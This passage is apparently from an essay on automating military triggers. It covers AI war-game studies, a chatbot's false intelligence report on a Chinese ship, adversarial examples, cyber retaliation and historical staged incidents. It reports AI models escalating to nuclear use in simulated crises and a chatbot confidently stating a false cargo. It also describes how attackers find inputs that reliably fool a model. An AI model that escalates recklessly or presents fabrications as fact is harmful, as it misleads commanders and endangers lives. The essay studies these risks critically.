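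Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not expose an error it makes every time. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 language models five times each on a graduate economics exam. Without being asked to explain their answers, the models got 55% of the ordinary questions right on average. Adding an irrelevant detail cut accuracy to 44%, but consistency between runs barely changed, going from 0.860 to 0.867 on a scale where 1 means the answers were always the same. A designer who treated agreement between runs as a sign of accuracy would have missed the drop. The averages include some weak models, since scores on the ordinary questions ranged from 27% to 83%, and an economics exam is very different from a radar screen. But a model could plausibly misread a trigger in the same way, with an irrelevant detail consistently pushing it towards the wrong answer.

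Models' vision looked far worse in the summer of 2026. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions in a drawing. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which was strong at reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. The human average comes from only three people, and newer models have replaced all six tested. Still, in the later results from Kelly and colleagues, most of the remaining errors were also in visual perception. Such errors matter most for a model that has to interpret satellite photographs or drone video. A model that receives distances and speeds directly from a radar avoids much of the problem.

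### Nuclear crises played by AI models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested something closer to the decision itself. He had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline.

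On each turn, both players assessed the situation in writing, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose simultaneously from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score, such as 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

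The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes, or went further | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

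These models were choosing what to do. A trigger has the narrower job of determining what has happened, but three of the results are still relevant to it.

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of those without a deadline and in all of those with one. A warning of incoming missiles always brings a deadline, because the missiles are due to land, so a model that is cautious in unhurried tests may not be cautious when it receives a real warning. Payne concludes that safety tests have to vary the time pressure as well as the scenario.

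The models also had to predict attacks, and some of them missed the largest ones. In one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would order a conventional mobilisation on the final turn, noting that it had repeatedly threatened more than it did. GPT-5.2 instead chose a broad nuclear campaign. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but still predicted only a threat. Gemini had learned from a long record without such attacks to expect none, and a model would learn the same from the real records of nuclear warning.

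Finally, Payne built accidents into the game. A nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more violent, and only the player who had made it knew that this was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Both times GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war, it had chosen a lower level and an accident escalated the move. The opponent could judge only by the attack itself, which had really happened. Some players planned to exploit the fear their accidents had caused.

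There is good reason to be cautious about these numbers. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that the effects of the deadlines are hard to separate from those of the scenarios they came with. Newer models have replaced the ones he used. The rules also rewarded escalation, because whoever acted more aggressively on a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Some prompts told the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again. No people played under the same rules, so the results cannot show that people would have been more restrained. Payne also says that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

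In two war-game studies from 2024, one by Rivera and colleagues and one by Lamparth and colleagues, language models tended to escalate. In the second, they were also more aggressive than human national security experts. The models tested are now several generations old.

### Can AI buy time?

Some researchers who take the dangers seriously have made a good case for putting AI into warning systems. Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that more autonomous systems, properly used, could make nuclear operations more reliable, prevent accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. They also warned about automation bias, and thought that states afraid of losing their ability to retaliate would be the most likely to automate recklessly. Scharre and Michael Depp wrote in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command offered opportunities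 as well as risks.

Calculations support the argument about time. In the model of unresolved alarms that Barrett and colleagues used, if leaders had 11 minutes to decide, the chance that at least one alarm during a thirty-day crisis would still be unexplained at the deadline was about 60%. If AI halved the average time needed to explain an alarm, that chance would fall to about 4%. More sensitive equipment would probably raise more alarms, but twice as many would increase the chance to only about 8%. With five minutes to decide, halving the time would help much less, reducing the chance from over 99% to about 71%.

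AI could also find information that people have mislaid, such as Norway's advance notice of its 1995 rocket launch. A similar failure had much worse consequences in late February 2026, when an American missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators traced the strike to a missed note from an intelligence analyst and to computer systems that did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. AI can easily check a target list against every note on file, which is tedious for people, and the military hopes it will prevent such oversights. However, the note was missed even though the military was already using AI on a large scale to select targets in that war.

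The calculation assumes that AI explains the alarms correctly, but a model that quickly dismissed a real attack as a false alarm would look just as efficient. Governments might also give up the minutes they gain, for example by accepting forces that have to launch sooner because the warning arrives faster. This is speculative, but states have often used better warning to support launching earlier.

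The larger problem is that Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green's argument for AI in warning supports AI that advises a person. Extra minutes are valuable because someone can use them to check the warning, and a machine that fires as soon as the score passes 0.95 would not use them. A reader can therefore accept nearly all of their argument and still have almost no reason to give AI authority to fire.

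Combining a fixed rule with a model makes some sense if the rule remains the trigger and the model can only block it, for instance when the model finds that a fuel leak explains both the explosion and the lost radio link. The written rule would still limit what the commander had authorised, and the model's errors could never cause a shot that the rule alone would not have triggered. Those errors would leave some real attacks unanswered, which a navy might well accept for boats with no crew.

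Little of this has yet been tried in nuclear warning. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) reported that nuclear uses of AI were clearly a lower priority at the Pentagon, though work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command. The Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used it for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran.

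### The Chinese ship

One piece of that intelligence analysis nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. CNN first reported this on 18 September 2026 (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). That spring, during the war with Iran, a report had circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

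The report began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of what followed. The chatbot drew on both public sources and classified intercepts, and got the cargo wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up this answer in the usual format for intelligence, and it went out to the rest of the military looking like any other report.

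Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were already in the air, and two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Then officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war."

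That may overstate it, since boarding a merchant ship is far short of war, though it would almost certainly have caused a serious dispute with China. The whole account rests on four anonymous people who spoke to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

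Nobody had given the chatbot any authority, and people were involved at every step. An analyst asked the question, others passed the report along, commanders sent up the aircraft, and officials stopped them. Everyone except those officials accepted a false claim about a very rare event, though such a claim should have required unusually good evidence.

The analyst clearly showed automation bias by sending on the chatbot's definite answer without finding the error, though the material that later exposed it was presumably available. Defense One (2026) describes research that helps explain this. Wharton School researchers found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the models even when they know the models are wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that flattering chatbots give users false confidence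 and confirm what they already believe. If the analyst already suspected the ship, such a chatbot could have presented that suspicion as a finding.

The commanders made a slightly different mistake, because they may not have known that they were relying on a machine. An officer who reads an analyst's report assumes that somebody has weighed the sources, which is normally sensible. The analyst formatted the report with AI, which removed signs that might have made a reader suspicious, such as odd wording or a missing source. Warnings about automation bias would not have helped readers who thought a person had written the report.

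Because a cargo ship is slow, the officials had time to recheck the evidence while the aircraft were on their way. With a missile in flight, they might have had a few minutes. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues point out in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that developers already advertise systems that both analyse battlefield data and act on it. Such a system could go from the wrong answer to the interception without giving officials time to recheck the evidence.

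According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the services have no joint rules for catching AI mistakes when they identify and select targets. Schuler likewise describes organisations using different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

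An error like this could affect a nuclear decision even if no one connects AI to the warning sensors. NORAD's procedures, as Bruce Blair described them, let strategic intelligence count as one of the two indications needed for high confidence in an attack. If officers still follow roughly those procedures, an intelligence report containing an AI model's error and a single faulty sensor would be enough to produce that confidence.

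## Spoofed triggers: forged evidence, cut communications and false attribution

The false report about the Chinese ship was an honest mistake. Someone who wanted American forces to board the ship could have tried to cause the same error deliberately, perhaps by planting a false document among the public information the chatbot used. Accidents happen at random, but a forger can study a system, choose the worst moment and keep trying until something works.

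A forger can fake an attack, a loss of contact with the commander, or the attacker's identity. In the case of the six boats, each type of forgery would benefit different people.

| What someone fakes | What an enemy gains | What a third party gains | What an insider gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack | The boats waste ammunition on decoys, or misfire so often that the navy switches the rule off | The boats start a fight with somebody else | A reason to shoot that headquarters would not have accepted |
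| Loss of contact | The boats act without anyone who might recognise a decoy | Half the trigger, at the price of a jammer | Freedom from a commander who might say no |
| The attacker's identity | The return fire goes to someone else | Two navies each believe the other fired first | A culprit who suits the insider's politics |

An enemy has little reason to trick a system into retaliating against the enemy's own cities. But it could set off harmless false alarms until the owners stopped trusting the system, and then attack. A forger who wants the retaliation is more likely to be a third party or an insider, since neither expects to be the target.

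### Forging an attack

Officers rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing data from different sources. To fool them, an outsider would have had to create false signals on satellites and radars at once, with matching times and flight paths. An insider has an easier job, because data from many sensors comes together in a few computers. In November 1979, a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live display by accident, but someone with access could have put it there deliberately.

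Andrew Futter, who studies how hacking affects nuclear weapons, quotes the Global Zero Commission on Nuclear Risk Reduction, which asked whether state or non-state hackers could make early-warning networks falsely report an attack, and what would happen if an insider helped them. These questions are worrying, but they aren't evidence that anyone can do it.

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that cyberattacks which exploit trust in data carry the greatest risk of escalation. A likely reason is that false data is harder to notice than missing data. Operators notice when a radar goes dead, but a radar showing forged echoes seems to be working. Once officers suspect a forgery, they may also doubt true readings, which would help an enemy preparing a real attack.

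Learned models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted so that the model reliably gives the wrong answer (Avin and Amadae, 2019, *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*). By 2019, researchers had studied the problem heavily for several years without finding a robust solution.

These inputs differ from ordinary sensor faults because the attacker chooses ones that work. Suppose one in a million harmless patterns of readings would make a model report an attack. A random fault would produce one of them only by luck. An attacker with a copy of the model could try ten million patterns in private, find about ten that work, and send the best one. Engineers who had tested the model on random faults would have rated it as excellent, which would be accurate for faults but would give no indication of how the model would handle this attacker.

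Running the model several times and firing only if all the answers agree would not stop this attacker, who can search for an input that fools the model every time. The attacker needs to find only one such input, not everything that would set off the trigger.

The attacker still has to get the pattern through a real sensor, and shaping a radar echo is much harder than editing a file. Avin and Amadae are therefore also concerned about systems at the edges of nuclear command, such as satellites that relay images, simulators that planners use to test strategies, and networks that bring news to officials. Governments are more likely to introduce machine learning there than in the core systems, whose security has improved significantly.

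### Cutting the link

Loss of contact is the weakest condition because someone can meet it without forging anything. If a jammer drowns out the frigate's radio for ninety seconds, the boats really have lost contact, so a check for false data will find nothing wrong. Encryption doesn't help either, because the boats can use it to confirm that a message came from their commander only if a message arrives.

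The opposite trick, stopping the boats from returning fire, is much harder. An enemy could try to keep restarting their clock with fake radio messages, but would need the commander's codes. Cryptography therefore protects well against faked contact from the commander, but it gives no protection if an enemy keeps the commander from making contact.

The navy's planners expect the enemy to jam the radio before any attack, so ordinary jamming will meet half of the trigger even if the enemy doesn't know about the rule. A delay longer than ninety seconds would rule out brief faults, but not jamming, which could go on for days in a war.

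Something similar could happen to nuclear forces. Some satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which specialists call entanglement. Avin and Amadae note that a country might attack such a satellite to win a conventional battle, perhaps without knowing that nuclear forces use it, and the victim might mistake the loss for an attack on its nuclear weapons. If the victim also had a rule that gave a machine more authority over those weapons when communications failed, the attack would help trigger that rule.

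An insider can cut a link by switching off a transmitter or by not answering. An officer who has advance authority and wants to decide alone has a strong incentive to give up early on trying to contact the capital.

Lost contact is also poor evidence of what has happened to a country's leaders. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once Perimeter had detected a nuclear explosion, it treated an inactive link to the Soviet leadership as a sign that the leaders were dead, though they might equally have been alive and the cable broken.

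### Should cyber defenders have advance authority?

Attackers are hardest to identify on computer networks, where the pressure to respond automatically is also strong. Feaver and Geers find three reasons to think that the defenders of those networks need something like the authority Eisenhower gave his generals.

- **Speed.** Malicious code can do its damage before a commander has collected any evidence. Feaver and Geers think that even a subordinate with advance authority may be too slow, so some automation is inevitable.
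- **Surprise.** The best attacks exploit flaws that only the attacker knows about. When Feaver and Geers were writing, antivirus companies routinely gathered over 100,000 new samples of malicious code a day, and many attacks still got through.
- **Specialization.** Few political leaders understand the technology well enough to direct a response in detail. They could give better guidance by deciding on the outcomes they want well before a crisis.

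Surprise is also an argument against letting a machine strike back. Because nobody can predict the next attack, the rule for retaliating has to be loose, which makes it easier to satisfy with forged evidence. Feaver and Geers recognise part of this problem when they say leaders would struggle to write conditions as careful as those of the nuclear era.

Their claim about speed also needs some qualification, which they provide elsewhere in the chapter when they write that cyber operations typically move at human speed, through many steps at which defenders can spot them. Both descriptions can be true of one attack, since an intruder may spend months inside a network and then wipe it in minutes. Defenders have a long time to find the intruder, very little time once the wiping starts, and as long as they like afterwards to decide whom to punish.

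The case against advance authority rests on the difficulty of attribution and on the lower stakes. Most investigations trace an attack only as far as a hacked, abandoned computer. In 2008 the Pentagon found malicious code on the networks of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, and called it the most serious cyberattack it had ever suffered. Investigators suspected a foreign intelligence agency, perhaps Russian, but could not determine exactly who was responsible. The response still worked. Someone had brought the code in on a USB flash drive, so the Pentagon banned flash drives worldwide.

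Advance authority to use nuclear weapons was meant for cases where an attack had killed the country's leaders. A cyberattack is unlikely to kill the president, and its effects are often temporary, so someone with proper authority will usually be available to decide how to respond. Retaliation can also wait. Iran may have taken two years to respond to Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged its nuclear programme. After North Korea hacked Sony Pictures, President Barack Obama promised a response at a time and place of America's choosing.

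Feaver and Geers therefore conclude that authority granted in advance suits defence far better than offence. Defenders who block malicious traffic or isolate an infected computer don't need to know who sent the code, where the sender is or what they wanted. Network administrators already have the authority to do this. For example, they can have a flood of bogus requests discarded elsewhere on the Internet before it reaches its target.

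An attacker can also spoof a trigger for blocking, and could cause a hospital's own defences to disconnect the hospital by making ordinary traffic look hostile. But the administrators can normally reconnect it once they notice. The harm from a wrong decision (*W*) is usually small, and the loss from waiting (*L*) may be the whole network, so blocking looks much more like Iron Dome than Perimeter.

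Feaver and Geers leave some room for striking back. If an attack on critical infrastructure is under way and there is no time to consult anyone, US Cyber Command might stop the hostile process on the attacking computer. If that failed, it might shut down the computer or, in an extreme case, physically destroy it. They would allow this against the immediate source of the attack even if nobody knew who was behind it, but they would require positive attribution for significant retaliation.

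This is roughly the rule that would keep the six boats close to self-defence, by letting them fire only at a vessel that is firing on them and only while it keeps firing. But the analogy is weaker than it looks. A vessel's crew usually know that it is firing, while the owner of an attacking computer often has no idea, and the same computer may be running part of a hospital or a power grid. Feaver and Geers recognise this and would have Cyber Command weigh the risk and limit the damage, but that judgement is difficult to write into software.

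They also thought that an aggressive counter-attack would need so much human planning that authorising it in advance might make little difference. The need for planning was already becoming a less reliable obstacle in 2019, when Avin and Amadae described how machine learning could speed up the search for flaws in an opponent's systems. If software can find a way into the attacking computer within minutes, the people who write the rules can no longer assume that automatic counter-attack is too difficult.

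### MonsterMind

The best-known allegation of an automatic cyber counter-attack dates from August 2014, when Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked National Security Agency (NSA) documents, told *Wired* magazine about a program called MonsterMind. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, the software would constantly watch for traffic patterns that indicated known or suspected foreign attacks, and could retaliate without human involvement. Engadget's *Snowden* (2014) describes blocking as the program's main job and retaliation as a separate capability.

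Snowden objected that attackers often route attacks through innocent countries. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital."

In his example, the United States might blame Russia for an attack by someone in China, and it might strike a computer whose owners had no part in the attack. Better attribution would solve only the first problem. Even if the NSA knew that the attacker was in China, a strike on the computer sending the traffic would still hit the hospital. If MonsterMind had only blocked the traffic, the hospital would at worst have lost its connection to some American networks.

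Snowden's privacy objection applies to blocking as well. SecurityWeek's *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show* quotes his argument that the NSA would have to intercept all traffic entering the country, including private messages, to recognise malicious traffic.

He also said that NSA hackers accidentally disabled a major Internet router in Syria in 2012 while trying to break into it, temporarily cutting off access there. If that is right, skilled people on a planned operation caused serious unintended damage. A program that had to choose a target and strike it within seconds could easily do worse.

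The reports about MonsterMind all go back to *Wired*, which had interviewed Snowden and reviewed some of the leaked documents, and they describe a program still in development. The NSA declined to comment on the details. None of the reports shows that the agency finished MonsterMind or ever let it strike back.

### Who attacked the Olympics?

On 9 February 2018, the night of the Winter Olympics opening ceremony in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware later named Olympic Destroyer struck the Games' computers. It disrupted the website and broadcast systems, and many seats stayed empty because people could not print their tickets.

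The malware contained a hidden record of the software tools supposedly used to build it. This record exactly matched one from the Lazarus group, hackers whom the US government had linked to North Korea. SecurityWeek reported that the record appeared nowhere else in the database of Kaspersky, the Russian security company that investigated. A program that compared the malware with known samples could have found the match in seconds and, if it had authority to retaliate, would have attacked North Korea.

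Kaspersky's researchers found the match four days after the attack and thought it was too good to be true. They explain on Securelist, the company's research site, that they checked the record against the program's own code. The record described tools much older than any that could have produced the code, so someone must have copied it from a Lazarus file. They also found another version of the malware, apparently put together in a hurry after the attack, in which the makers had forgotten to add the fake record. The passwords were a smaller clue. According to Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018), the Olympics attackers used "123", while the North Korean attackers had always protected their operations with passwords of more than 30 characters.

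| Time after the attack | Development |
|---|---|
| 4 days | Kaspersky finds the match and distrusts it |
| About two weeks | Anonymous US officials tell reporters that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was posing as North Korea |
| About four weeks | Kaspersky publishes its evidence of the forgery |
| 32 months | The United States charges six GRU officers, and Britain publicly blames the GRU |

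The South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* (2018) reports the officials' claim and gives a likely motive, the International Olympic Committee's ban on the Russian team over doping. Kaspersky's findings were narrower. *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) announced technical evidence that someone had planted a false clue, but that evidence did not establish who had planted it.

The 32 months therefore exaggerate how long it took to find the truth. The indictment in the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) had to meet a legal standard, and governments often have diplomatic reasons to delay an accusation. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) says that Britain was by then more than 95% certain the GRU was responsible, and that the GRU had also tried to pass as Chinese hackers.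 But American officials still needed two weeks, probably with the help of secret intelligence, which is far longer than any automatic counter-attack would allow.

American prosecutors called the operation a failed "false flag", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian intelligence officers charged by US for cyberattacks* (2020). The forgers made some careless mistakes, but others may have been more careful. Researchers can count only the false flags that failed, so nobody knows how many have worked.

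A perfect match was weak evidence here because anyone with a Lazarus file could have copied the record. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, warns that different groups reuse the same code and that attackers sometimes copy another group's features to mislead investigators. A clue is more useful to a forger when it is easy to check automatically, because the forger can run the same check before attacking.

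### War games with hackable nuclear weapons

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used war games to study what leaders would do if they learned that an enemy could hack their nuclear command system. The 580 players were divided into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a territorial dispute with a rival of similar strength. The games included a milder crisis and a more severe one.

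The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four versions, with between 27 and 30 teams in each:

- the team could hack the rival's nuclear command, and the rival might be able to hack the team's;
- only the team had a way in;
- only the team was vulnerable;
- neither side had a way in.

They then recorded whether the team used nuclear weapons, put its forces on alert, delegated authority in advance, relied on automatic launch, or attacked the rival's nuclear forces.

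The games suggested that vulnerable states have no immediate incentive to strike first, although many scholars had predicted that they would do so for fear of losing control of their weapons. The riskiest behaviour came from teams that could hack the rival, because they became overconfident and were more willing to attack its nuclear forces. Some vulnerable teams created a different danger because they believed they could get around the weakness by delegating authority to lower commanders or automating the launch.

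That response is understandable, because missiles that don't need a link to the leaders can still launch if hackers cut it. But if the automatic system treats a dead link as part of its trigger, hackers who could previously only prevent a launch can help cause one.

The two tendencies would be especially dangerous together. An overconfident state might attack its rival's command network, believing this would prevent a missile launch. If the worried rival had automated its launch, the attack would meet the loss-of-contact condition, and a conventional strike near a sensor might appear to meet the remaining conditions. The attacker would not know about this risk if the rival had kept its automatic system secret.

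Games like these are useful because no public set of real cases exists, but they are limited evidence. The players knew that nobody would die, and they did not have to build or test the automatic system they chose, or explain it to their generals. Schneider and colleagues varied whether a team could hack or be hacked, not whether its sensors showed a forged attack. The results mainly suggest which options, including automation, tempt people under pressure.

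### Could a third party start a nuclear war?

Strategists use the term "catalytic war" for a war that an outsider sets off between two other powers. An extremist group, or a state that wanted both powers out of the way, might forge signs of an American attack on Russia and wait for Russia to retaliate. This has never happened, so the case for taking it seriously rests on reasoning rather than past examples.

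There are good reasons to think a forged attack unlikely. Feaver and Geers observe that ballistic missiles can be traced to where they were launched. To fake an American attack, a forger would have to produce false signs of launches over American missile fields and matching radar tracks, or corrupt both sets of data inside the Russian system. Avin and Amadae take such threats seriously but admit that it isn't always easy to describe how hacking a peripheral system would lead to an unauthorised launch.

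The forger would also need a motive. A state capable of such a forgery would probably suffer from the fallout and the economic collapse, and would have to fear the survivors if they discovered what it had done. A group that wanted a catastrophe would not be deterred by this, but it is much less likely to have the skill.

The record of real cyberattacks is also fairly reassuring. Schneider describes scholars who examined past cases and found little evidence that cyber operations lead to escalation. They suggest that people react less emotionally to cyberattacks, that cyber operations give governments more room to bargain, and that civilian and military cyber resources depend on each other. Feaver and Geers expect that the circumstances of a real cyber war would make the attacker's identity clear. Rivals can also ask each other about an attack. In 2013 the White House and the Kremlin set up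 a direct line between their cybersecurity officials to manage a cyber crisis.

Most of these reasons depend on people staying calm, wondering why an attack would come today, or picking up the telephone and believing the answer. The governments that showed restraint in Schneider's work did so because their leaders chose not to hit back, and an automatic reply would take that choice away. Forging an attack would still be very hard if the trigger required seismic shocks, radiation and a jump in air pressure. A trigger that relied on one warning display would offer much less protection, and extra sensors would not help against a forger who could fool them all.

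Catalytic war is therefore unlikely while people make the decision, and somewhat more likely if both powers automate it. A forger would probably have a better chance with smaller systems, where one false signal and a jammed radio might be enough. With these systems, a third party could also fire a few real shots if the forgery failed.

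## Manufactured triggers: staged and provoked attacks

Someone who manufactures a trigger relies on the sensors working, whereas a forger has to fool them. For example, the militia fires real bullets into one of the six boats to make the boats shoot.

### An explosion on the railway

In 1931 the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force that guarded Japan's railway in north-east China, planned to gather near the city of Mukden and strike the main Chinese force there if Chinese troops attacked. Some of the officers who held this conditional authority wanted to conquer the whole region, Manchuria, though the cabinet in Tokyo did not.

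At about 10 p.m. on 18 September, an explosion broke part of one rail beside a Chinese barracks outside Mukden. The damage was so slight that the next train passed over it and arrived on time. By 11:30 Japanese troops were attacking the barracks and the walled city, and by 7:30 the next morning they held the arsenal and the airfield. Other units went into action along about 400 miles of railway. The army's commander, General Honjo, first heard of the fighting from a newspaper agency and ordered his forces to follow the existing plans.

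The Tokyo war crimes tribunal, the International Military Tribunal for the Far East (IMTFE), ruled in 1948 that Japanese officers had planned the entire Mukden incident. *Japanese Aggression Against China*, a chapter of the judgment, describes a company commander in Fushun, an hour and a half from Mukden, who had orders to leave if a certain emergency arose. Before 18 September, he had asked the local police what they would do if something happened in Mukden that day and he was called away. The defence argued that he had guessed the date.

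The plan called for a counter-attack, which became a conquest because nobody could make the officers stop. A Japanese consul urged Colonel Itagaki, the senior staff officer in Mukden, to negotiate. Itagaki accused him of interfering with military command, and a major drew his sword. The next day, the cabinet decided not to let the fighting spread. The war minister then showed the prime minister a daily map with a line the army was not supposed to cross, but the army crossed it almost every day.

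Rumours of the plot had reached Tokyo in advance, and the war minister had sent a general to stop it. The tribunal found that this general was the plot's leader in Tokyo. He was letting his hosts entertain him at an inn when the shooting started. In 1932 the Lytton Commission, a League of Nations inquiry, rejected the claim of self-defence, according to *After the Enquiry*. Seventeen years after the explosion, the tribunal found that Japan had staged the incident.

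### Seven shots at Mainila

In *Note of M. Molotov, Commissar for Foreign Affairs* (1939), Molotov accused Finnish artillery of firing seven shots at Soviet troops near the border village of Mainila on 26 November, killing four and wounding nine. He said the troops had not fired back because they had strict orders not to let anyone provoke them. Finland replied that the shots had come from the Soviet side and that its border guards had logged them. Thurston, an American diplomat in Moscow, forwarded this reply to Washington in *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Thurston) to the Secretary of State*.

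The Soviet Union and Finland had a non-aggression pact, and a promise not to attack loses its force if the other side attacks first. The shells therefore gave Moscow a way out. According to *November 26, 1939*, a short account of the incident, Moscow demanded that Finland pull its troops back 12 to 16 miles, renounced the pact when Finland refused, and broke off relations on 29 November. The Soviet Union invaded the next day.

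Moscow officially blamed Finland until the Soviet Union collapsed. Russian archives then showed that detailed invasion plans were ready by the end of November 1939, and in 1994 President Yeltsin acknowledged that the war had resulted from Stalin's aggressive policy. Historians generally think the Soviet side fired the shells, but there is much less evidence about who ordered the shelling than there is for Mukden.

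The plotters at Mukden and Mainila had to blame someone else for a real event, as the makers of the Olympics malware blamed North Korea. A government that can get its opponent to fire doesn't need to lie about who did it.

### Getting the other side to fire first

The navy that owns the six boats could meet both conditions of their rule without faking anything, by steering them at a nervous coastguard until it fired and cutting contact with them. The boats' logs would accurately show that the coastguard had fired first.

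The enemy could exploit the same rule. To get film of a foreign machine killing fishermen, it could jam the radio, hide a gunboat in a fishing fleet and fire a few rounds into a hull to provoke return fire.

The enemy could also stay just below the threshold. Its gunners might land shots fifty metres from a boat, then thirty, then ten, until the shock sensors registered a near miss as a hit. The boats would then fire on a crew who could truthfully say they had never hit anything. If the boats did nothing, the enemy would have learned how close it could fire without being fired on. The navy might then make the trigger more sensitive, and a practice shell could set it off.

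In September 1964, American officials considered deliberately provoking North Vietnam. Teaching American History's *Draft of Plan of Action for South Vietnam* proposes actions that would look legitimate, worry North Vietnam and probably provoke a military response at some point. That response was meant to give the United States good grounds to escalate if it wished, and the United States was to control the timing.

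President Johnson's actual order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 314* (1964), was more cautious. It resumed naval patrols off North Vietnam, but initially kept them well beyond the 12-mile limit and clearly separate from South Vietnamese raids on the coast.

That separation mattered because of events a month earlier. South Vietnamese commandos, with American planning and training, had attacked the island of Hon Me on the night of 30 July. The American destroyer Maddox then patrolled nearby, collecting signals intelligence. On 2 August North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the ship. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) treats that attack as beyond doubt.

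The fullest account of the signals intelligence is *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, by Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency. He writes that the patrols were meant partly to "stimulate and record" North Vietnamese reactions. But separate offices ran the patrols and the raids, and he found no direct operational connection between them. The Americans probably provoked the attack of 2 August, but this is weak evidence that anyone in Washington intended to provoke it.

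### The attack that did not happen

On the night of 4 August, the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported another attack. Hanyok gives the sequence in Washington time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:40 a.m. | A warning of a possible attack arrives from an American listening post |
| 10:00 a.m. | The destroyers report that they are under attack |
| About 11:35 a.m. | The supposed battle ends |
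| By 2:00 p.m. | Johnson approves air strikes. At about this time the US commander in the Pacific reports that many of the contacts "appear doubtful" |
| 2:33 p.m. | The NSA issues a translation that looks like North Vietnam's own report of the battle |
| Just before 5:00 p.m. | Defense Secretary McNamara and the Joint Chiefs meet, and conclude that the attack happened |
| 10:30 p.m. | Strike aircraft begin taking off |

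The Turner Joy fired over 300 rounds at radar contacts that kept appearing and vanishing. Sonar operators reported more than two dozen torpedoes, but they were mostly hearing the destroyers' own propellers echo off the rudders during sharp turns. A Navy pilot overhead saw no boats. Within an hour of the action's end, Captain Herrick, who commanded the patrol, reported that it left "many doubts".

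The signals intelligence convinced Washington, but it was also wrong. The morning warning came from an intercepted order that named no target. Its phrase for "military operations" could also mean a long movement, and the boats were going to salvage two vessels damaged on 2 August. The listening post reported that the damaged vessels were under tow at almost the moment the destroyers opened fire. For the afternoon translation, the NSA had combined two unrelated messages into one, and that translation supplied two of the five pieces of evidence that McNamara and the chiefs relied on.

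This case falls between a misreading and a manufactured trigger. The crews made honest mistakes in the dark, and nobody staged an attack. But the NSA then left nearly 90% of the relevant signals intelligence out of its summaries, including the reports of the salvage work. Hanyok concludes that the people responsible wanted to support the Navy's claim and withheld the evidence that would have undermined it, though he does not think this was a conspiracy.

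Johnson's motives are less clear. He was running for election against Barry Goldwater, a noted hawk, and was under pressure not to look weak. Some have suggested that he saw the first warning as a way to get a resolution through Congress. The Gulf of Tonkin Resolution gave him very wide authority to intervene in Southeast Asia. At the peak, over half a million American troops served there.

Hanyok's study appeared in a classified journal in 2001. Senior NSA officials tried to block its release, according to the National Security Archive, but the agency published it in 2005. NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005) was written to dispute Hanyok's account of how the agency had handled the intelligence, but it called his case against a second attack even more convincing than earlier ones.

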